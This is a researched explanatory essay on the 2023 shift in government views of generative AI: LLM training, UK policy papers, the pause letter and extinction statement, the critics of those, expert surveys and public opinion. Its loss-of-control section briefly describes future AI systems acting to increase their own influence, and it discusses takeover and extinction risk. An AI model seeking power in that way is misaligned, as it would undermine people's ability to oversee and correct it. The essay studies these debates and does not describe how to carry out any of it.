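# Why governments came to treat generative AI as a risk: the concerns of 2023 and the evidence for them

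## What changed in 2023: from ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Most of the political attention in 2023 went to one type, the large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Large language models are the basis of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and of its competitors. Within little more than a year of ChatGPT's release, China issued rules for generative AI, the US president signed an executive order on AI, the European Union agreed on a law, and 28 countries joined in a declaration about the most capable systems. Many governments had until then discussed AI mostly as a source of growth. They continued to do so, but now also discussed the jobs it might displace, the cyberattacks it might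 make easier, and whether people could keep control of more capable future systems.

ChatGPT was mainly a new way to use existing technology. OpenAI (2022) built it on a model that had finished training early that year, gave it a dialogue format and released it free on the web as a "research preview". Using outside web-traffic data rather than company figures, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Even a much lower figure would have mattered politically, because legislators could now see for themselves, without a briefing, what a language model could do and how confidently it could be wrong.

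### How developers build a large language model

Companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build these models in two phases. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, describes both plainly.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model millions or billions of documents, and the model predicts the next word at each point in the text (strictly the next "token", often a fragment of a word). The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The predictions start out random, but by the end the model is better than people at predicting the next word of a randomly chosen document. This stage uses most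 of the computing power and gives the model most of its core abilities, because predicting the next line of a computer program or a legal brief well depends on regularities in code or in law. In 2023 the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, which few organisations could pay, and the government expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions or even billions.

The second phase, fine-tuning, uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset to steer how the model behaves. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, a "reward model", to score answers. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its answers would score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from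 human feedback.

The scores reflect what the trainers preferred, which may differ from what is true or useful. OpenAI conceded at launch that this stage of training had "no source of truth", and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It also reported that the chatbot was too wordy, partly because trainers had favoured long answers that looked comprehensive. Wordiness is a trivial fault, but it is an example of what researchers call an alignment problem, a difficulty in making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

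### Why developers could not list a model's abilities in advance

A programmer writes the instructions for ordinary software and can work out from them what the program will do. The developers of a language model specify only a learning process, which produces a large set of numbers that do not translate into rules a person could read. This is why the UK government said such systems were "black boxes" even to the companies that make them.

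Scaling laws let developers forecast fairly reliably how accurately a model will predict the next word, based on the amount of computing power and data used to train it. Average performance across many other tests tends to rise with that accuracy, but individual skills are harder to forecast. For example, scaling laws could not have predicted the jump in calculus scores from GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-4, which OpenAI released only months later. GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored at about the human median.

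Researchers have reported "emergent" skills, such as arithmetic, that were absent from smaller models and appeared above a certain size. Others doubt that much really emerged, and think the models were following instructions and matching patterns from their training data. The UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), for which officials consulted over 50 experts, describes this dispute but does not settle it. Regulators faced much the same practical difficulty on either view, because no one could reliably predict which particular skills the next model would have.

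Testing a model before release gives only a rough minimum for what it can do, because its abilities also depend on how people use it. Asking a model to reason "step by step" noticeably improved its results in mathematics and logic. Users can connect it to a web browser or a calculator. They can also wrap it in a program that makes it draw up a plan and carry it out, which turns it into an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. The agents of 2023 were poor, and the best known, AutoGPT, often got stuck in loops. But such additions cost very little compared with pre-training, and outsiders can make them after release.

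OpenAI used the launch of ChatGPT partly to fill this gap. It asked the public to report harmful answers and help it find "novel risks", and it offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. This is a sensible way to learn about a product with mild faults, but it is worrying if some of the faults might be serious.

### The starting point: growth, skills and sector rules

Regulators usually deal with products that have a purpose, and the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) took the same approach to AI. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented this white paper, a formal statement of policy plans, to Parliament on 29 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT and two weeks after the release of GPT-4.

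The government wanted the framework to promote growth and prosperity, increase public trust in AI, and strengthen the UK's position as a global leader. Trust was largely a means to growth, since people who distrust a technology will be slow to adopt it. In her foreword Donelan listed over £2.5 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, a further £900 million for computing facilities and £117 million for new doctoral students.

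The government decided not to legislate at first. It wrote five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. It planned no new AI regulator, but might later place a legal duty on existing ones to take account of the principles. It reasoned that risk depends on use, so a chatbot that summarises a long article presents very different dangers from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

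The approach suits an AI tool for reading scans or pricing insurance, where a regulator already knows the field, but the government acknowledged that it suits large language models badly. Such a model was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and a defect in it could quickly affect every product that other firms had built on it. The government still judged it "premature" to take specific action, because doing so might stifle innovation and slow adoption. It promised to watch the models closely and suggested monitoring the computing power used in training, perhaps with compulsory reports on models above a certain size.

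The concerns that would dominate the autumn were already present but received little space. Donelan acknowledged that some people feared for their jobs, but said AI would complement their work and take over the dull parts. A box of hypothetical examples included language models helping unskilled hackers run phishing campaigns, which use fraudulent messages to trick people into giving access or installing malicious software. Existential risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match people across most intellectual tasks, was mentioned in part of one sentence, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a future unit to monitor.

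Many governments, but not all, started from the same position as Britain. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) points out that China had adopted rules for online recommendation systems in 2021 and for AI-generated fakes in 2022, and that the EU had been preparing its AI Act for years. The White House had published voluntary guidelines on fairness and transparency in automated decisions shortly before ChatGPT appeared. According to the paper, ChatGPT moved American policymakers' attention from the harms of particular uses towards the risks of what the models themselves might be able to do. This is the interpretation of participants in a workshop that Google helped to organise, and such a shift would be hard to measure. By October 2023, members of Congress had held more than a dozen hearings on AI and introduced more than 50 bills.

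### A timeline, November 2022 to December 2023

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March:** An open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **31 March:** Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT on privacy grounds.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a US Senate hearing on AI.
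- **30 May:** AI researchers and company heads published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **21 June:** Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, gave a speech setting out his plans for AI legislation.
- **July:** China issued interim measures for generative AI services open to the public.
- **21 July:** Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
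- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **1–2 November:** The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **8 December:** EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act.

Much of this was talk, some of it from the industry, but Italy's order and China's measures imposed legal obligations on companies in 2023. The EU's agreement still needed a final text, which followed in May 2024.

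The stated aims of the Bletchley meeting were to consider the risks of AI, especially in the most advanced systems, and to discuss how countries could reduce them together (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). The UK government (2023) announced in its press release that 28 countries, including both the United States and China, had agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The EU also agreed to it.

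### The discussion paper of October 2023

The UK government, which hosted the summit, published *Frontier AI* (2023) a week beforehand, on 25 October, to give delegates with different vocabularies and views a common text. It used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The term overlaps with generative AI, but the two are not the same. DALL·E 3, an image generator, is generative AI, but the government excluded it because it cannot perform a wide enough range of tasks.

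Officials called the document a discussion paper and said it did not represent government policy, so quoting it as the British position is a mistake. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who pioneered the methods behind current AI; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. The others were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. They only supplied comments, and the paper does not represent their views either. The review gave people who disagree about AI a chance to object to the draft, which has some value but is far from a consensus.

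Two annexes accompanied the paper. Annex A covers future risks, with five scenarios for 2030, and Annex B covers safety and security risks from generative AI. The government added a fuller report on the 2030 scenarios as Annex C in April 2025. The paper had some influence despite its modest status. The government later credited it and related official research with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety, in its response to the consultation on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

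The main text sorts the risks under three headings:

- **Societal harms** include a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias.
- **Misuse** means harm by people who use AI deliberately for that purpose, and the examples are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.
- **Loss of control** covers two routes: people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could not easily take them back, or the systems might act to increase their own influence.

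A danger that took up part of a sentence in the March white paper had its own chapter in the October paper, but official estimates of its likelihood had changed much less. In Annex A, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. Officials acknowledged that they had concentrated on evidence for risks and that some experts considered those risks overstated, so the paper does not offer a balanced account of risks and benefits.

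The paper nonetheless opens with the benefits of AI, including drug discovery, safer transport, better public services and the potential to raise "the productivity of workers of all kinds", and discusses risk only afterwards. Later it cites gains among consultants and call-centre staff. The government still presented AI as a productivity tool, but now described its risks as well. It even defined the overarching risk as a loss of trust in the technology, reasoning that this would permanently deny people its benefits. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also puts benefits first, with an opening sentence about AI's "enormous global opportunities".

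## Expert warnings and public opinion

In the spring of 2023, several of the best-known AI researchers warned publicly that the technology could become dangerous, and hundreds of their colleagues signed similar statements. Someone who has worked on neural networks for decades and is frightened by them is not ignorant of the subject, but he may still be wrong. Weather forecasters improve over years because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather, while people who forecast the effects of machines more capable than themselves have had no comparable feedback. Surveys and polls cannot settle whether a belief is true either, because they only measure how many people hold it.

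### Three warnings in ten weeks

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Fortune (2023) described as among the most vocal supporters of AI regulation. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It presented the feared harms as questions: whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation.

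The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. The letter also listed longer-term measures that regulators could have adopted without a pause: a dedicated authority, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

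Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not, as Communications of the ACM noted. The count eventually reached 31,810, but the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names early on, after the text leaked. It also explained that its staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Some of them later hedged. A signature therefore shows that a person shared the general alarm, but is much weaker evidence that they agreed with any particular sentence.

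Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, did not sign. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company in 2013. Newspapers presented this as a break with Google. He corrected them the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which in his view had "acted very responsibly" (Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reproduces the message).

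Hinton's worries were broader than the headlines about them. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that one of his main concerns was that fake text and images would leave the average person unable to tell what was true. He expected AI to take over drudge work and thought that it "might take away more than that". He saw no obvious way to stop "bad actors" from using it, and he thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less. Resigning from a senior post is a bigger sacrifice than adding a name to a web page, so his departure is good evidence that he was sincere.

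On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the third warning, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. This time the organisers had confirmed each signature by email or in person.

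The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short because it thought researchers found it hard to voice their worst fears. It wanted the statement to create "common knowledge" that many experts took these risks seriously. Researchers who worry privately may stay silent if they think they are alone, but they can see from a public list of signatories that others share their concern.

The May statement from the Center for AI Safety asked for a priority but proposed no law, pause or test, which helps to explain why its signatories differed from those of the March letter. The institute's letter had asked companies to stop their most valuable work, and the heads of the three companies furthest ahead with commercial products did not sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the May statement, which drew wider agreement but gave governments almost no guidance on what to do.

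### "Stochastic Parrots" and the case for present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The title refers to their view that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They objected strongly to the institute's use of their work. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

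The group published its full reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) named harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products, synthetic media spread prejudice and polluted the information people rely on, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. The group attributed the letter's emphasis to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a top moral priority, which they called a dangerous ideology.

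Their reply also makes an argument about responsibility that does not depend on the claim about distraction. Describing a program as a "powerful digital mind" treats it as the author of what it produces, but they wanted the law to focus on the people who built and sold it. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, migrants and artists, to have a say.

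DAIR's charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is a little too strong. The Future of Life Institute had asked for liability rules and for watermarks, which DAIR had itself recommended. But it discussed job losses and propaganda mostly as future possibilities, and it did not mention copyright or the workers who filter violent material out of training data. DAIR also pointed out an embarrassing footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially" catastrophic effects.

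Other researchers had more practical reasons for not signing the letter. One at the University of California, Irvine, who had spent five or six years studying how language models work, told Murray that the letter lacked concrete dangers and workable plans. He worried that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to use them in critical places but too unreliable for such uses. This concern is about people trusting weak systems too much, and better capabilities might even reduce it. Mitchell also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute answered that a rule could limit the amount of computation used in training, a measure the UK government was considering for reporting purposes in its white paper that week.

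The institute replied to the main objection by saying that nobody had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the present harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Some people feared that a pause would let other countries catch up, and the institute answered that six months was too short for that. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. The comparison is encouraging, but those biologists were not competing for customers as AI companies are.

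### LeCun's dissent and the question of motive

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and in 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He was the only one of the three who did not sign the extinction statement. He thought language models lacked the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that even animals have, and that it was therefore too early to design safeguards for machines with human-level intelligence. He also expected that engineers could give such machines goals that kept them under human direction.

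The three men knew the same mathematics and had worked on many of the same problems, but they disagreed about whether the technology might end in disaster. Knowing how neural networks learn evidently does not settle the question, so it has to be judged on the arguments, which the section on human control covers.

Critics also suspected the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American of "end-of-days hype" around many AI firms. A company might gain by calling its own product dangerous, because investors might take the danger as a sign of how powerful the product is. Alarm about distant dangers might also distract regulators from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, which were among the harms that Hanna and Bender wanted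 them to address.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the charge that talk about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. The charge depends on three claims: that hype and investment grew, that talk about extinction caused the growth, and that the growth drew attention away from present harms. The second claim is the weakest, because there is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's success could have attracted the investment and also frightened people about where the investment might lead. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation can certainly distract lawmakers. But it also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

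Commercial interest does not explain very well who signed, either. Many signatories were academics, and Hinton had just left his employer. Meta's leaders, who had as much to gain from hype as anyone, did not sign. But Meta let others run and modify some of its models, and strict rules for powerful models would have threatened that practice, so one could question LeCun's motives just as easily. An interested party's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

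### Which risks deserve attention first

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar*. His title summarises the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Homeowners insure against fire on this basis. Critics who call extinction speculative would therefore have to show that its probability is extremely low to justify setting it aside, and few of them attempted this.

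Price's opponents could point out a weakness in this principle. If any sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even at a tiny probability, then anyone who can imagine one can claim a place on the agenda, and the probability may be little more than a guess. The principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it does not show how much of a regulator's budget should go to that danger instead of to harms with known victims.

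Some people declined to take a side. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, belonged to an AI policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. VentureBeat reported that when she shared a new statement on AI harms, which Gebru had also signed, she added the group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". The UK House of Lords was more concerned about present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe but considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated, and warned policymakers not to let them distract from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

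The same paper criticizes both camps, arguing that people in rich countries choose which dangers count as important, and that neither the worry about extinction nor the worry about chatbots captures what AI does to people in the global South. It gives the example of Kenya, where disinformation campaigns did harm before language models arrived.

### Testing the distraction claim on readers

People mostly argued over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms by assertion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim that they do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific between February and June 2024. All were in the United States, except for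 1,500 people in the UK who took part in the second experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Participants in three of the groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. The fourth group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

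As expected, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines on those ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. The number in brackets is a p-value, roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

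| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 scale | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 scale | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 scale | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

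Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Most of the other estimates are slightly positive, and most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about politics. Participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which to discuss. Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see in months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the dispute as open. It contrasts the experiment with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential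 governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and notes that the experiment does not answer questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

The evidence from institutions is mixed. The American executive order of October 2023 covered civil and consumer rights as well as dangerous capabilities. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its 2021 grant, so the alarm of that spring had evidently not ended this source of funding. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The British organisers explained that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle those harms. This is a reasonable division of labour if the other processes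 do address them.

### What AI researchers said when surveyed

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, but a survey can also reach researchers who would never sign one. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the answers over time.

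*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, after both open letters and Hinton's departure, so their answers are not fully independent of those warnings. Some respondents had presumably signed the letters, and nearly all must have read about the warnings.

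In answer to one question, researchers estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority raised the mean by giving much higher figures. The question covered both extinction and a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses its say over what happens, so the median is not an estimate of extinction alone, though people often quote it that way.

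AI Impacts asked about the same danger in four different ways. DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave it at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts regarded the answers as consistent, and under every wording at least a large minority did take the danger seriously. But a gap of almost 14 percentage points is large for a change in phrasing, which suggests that the respondents were not reporting settled estimates.

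*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the full automation of all occupations much later, although the two sound very similar. Experts also disagree widely with one another. A separate panel in 2025 estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the panel put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

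It is hard to know which way the selection of respondents biases these surveys. People who expect little from AI may choose another field, which would leave those who believe in its power overrepresented. People who expect a disaster may also leave the field or refuse to enter it. Such selection effects can be large. Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the average answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers. The organisers attributed the gap largely to people with strong concerns choosing to attend, but also to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

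The people surveyed are also experts in only part of the question. A specialist in computer vision knows how to train a model, but whether an advanced system could do permanent damage to humanity depends just as much on how armies, markets and governments would react, and she has no special training in those. The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common in the profession, but I would not use the 5% figure in a calculation.

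Even researchers worried most about familiar risks. In the 2023 survey, 86% were concerned about deepfakes, the highest figure for any scenario, and more than 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion and about engineered weapons. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, bears more directly on which risks governments should address first. In late 2025, 272 experts from various countries rated 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group replied. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

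This looks far more alarming than the 2023 survey, but the study's threshold for catastrophe is much lower. It counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The ranking is more useful than the probabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Cyberattacks and jobs had been among governments' chief concerns in 2023, while concentrated power, one of DAIR's concerns, received much less official attention. The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies mostly responsible for addressing the risks.

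### What the public feared

When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it claimed public support by citing a recent poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future. Agreeing with a statement in a poll is easy, and the figure does not show how likely people thought the threat was, how soon they expected it, or whether they would give up anything to prevent it.

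More detailed questions give a different picture. Respondents in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harms, and that such a catastrophe was less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe, taken literally, would be far worse. They were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, even if they had just read about the end of humanity. People can therefore agree that AI threatens humanity and still worry more about jobs and misinformation.

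Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to mobilise the public. They concluded that warnings centred on extinction had failed to do so in any lasting way. People avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture, and cannot easily connect human extinction with their own lives. Concern rose when the messages dealt with employment, relationships and mental health. Because the study measured how people respond to messages, campaigners might reasonably use it to choose which danger to emphasise, but regulators should not use it to judge which danger is largest.

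People also tend to notice AI's more visible faults. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios, based on incidents in the news, about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, Waso denies that any African country has a name beginning with K. Participants widely recognised such errors but were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, for example in how a developer collects training data. Many wanted government and industry to deal with the risks, and many also expected users and the public to help. If people mostly judge AI by its output, their low concern about a hidden problem is weak evidence that the problem is small.

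At least some newspaper readers had met the idea of existential risk from AI before the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement put it on front pages. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined 55 articles that mentioned ChatGPT and contained words related to education. They appeared in the Canadian *Globe and Mail* and the British *Economist* up to 20 May 2023, ten days before the statement. The most common theme, in 27 articles, was the overwhelming scope of what the technology could do. Fear, vulnerability or existential risk featured in 19 articles and impending job losses in 18. Almost all the fearful articles came from the *Globe and Mail*. The sample is small and narrow.

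### Did the warnings move governments?

One argument that these warnings influenced governments is the order of events. By October 2023, after all three warnings, British officials devoted a chapter to losing control of AI, an existential risk they had barely mentioned in March. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the President's lectern in the European Parliament. The Future of Life Institute also reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the institute's letter to urge member states to act faster on AI ethics.

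But China and the EU had begun work on their rules before ChatGPT appeared, so the warnings cannot explain why they started. The institute dates its letter 22 March, while DAIR says it was published on 28 March. If DAIR is right, the white paper came out one day after the letter and Italy's order against ChatGPT three days after, so the warnings cannot have caused either. Italy also acted on privacy grounds, which the letter does not mention.

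The American record offers more mixed evidence that lawmakers were responding to the alarm. Members of Congress introduced many AI bills that year, but Christodorescu and colleagues found that most of them, like the executive order, concentrated on risks such as deceptive content, unexpected model capabilities and the transfer of technology to other countries. Of these, only unexpected capabilities come close to the danger described in the extinction statement. Deceptive content was a present harm that worried both Hinton and his critics, and technology transfer belongs to the rivalry with China.

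That rivalry was itself an important cause. According to the paper, the United States supported innovation at home and tried to control technological development abroad. China mainly feared that chatbots would produce content its censors would forbid, but it also wanted to lead in AI, so it narrowed its draft rules to services open to the public. The EU, which imports much of its technology, used regulation to influence products designed elsewhere. If a shared fear of extinction had driven policy, the three would probably have written more similar rules.

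Companies had their own reasons to talk to governments, and the voluntary commitments of July 2023 suited firms that preferred to regulate themselves. Industry may have steered the response, or the White House may have wanted quick results and been unable to get a law through Congress. The dates and texts fit both explanations equally well.

Public pressure probably had a limited influence on how governments came to see generative AI. In the surveys, people worried more about jobs, bias and misinformation than about catastrophe, and Trippenbach and colleagues found no lasting public movement behind the extinction warnings. The Bletchley agenda followed the experts' fears more closely than the public's. If the warnings affected governments, they more likely did so through scientists with access to ministers and officials than through public opinion.

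The hardest rival explanation to rule out is ChatGPT. Its success, followed by GPT-4, alarmed researchers and gave politicians a reason to act, so the warnings and the policies might have appeared in the same order even if neither had influenced the other. I think the products explain why so many governments acted in 2023, and national interests explain most of what they wrote. The warnings mattered most in getting Britain, and through the summit 27 other countries, to pay attention to the risk of losing control of the most capable systems. Before that spring, it would have been hard to raise the subject with ministers without embarrassment.

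### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time with the youth organisation Encode Justice. It called for American laws to address "current and future harms of AI", which included the concerns of both sides in that spring's argument. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 went much further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

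In 2023 the institute wanted a six-month pause in which laboratories and independent experts would write safety rules. The ban in its later statement has no end date and cannot be lifted until the public agrees. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns against replacing people in ever more roles and against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". DAIR had attacked the 2023 pause letter for ignoring the concentration of power.

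## Job displacement: forecasts, experiments and employment records

Job losses worried the public more than extinction did, and they are far easier to study because governments have counted jobs for generations. Within two weeks of GPT-4's release, economists had estimated how much work language models might affect, and within a few months researchers had run experiments measuring how much faster people worked with them. Employment records, however, took years to accumulate, and in late 2026 economists still disagree about how to interpret them.

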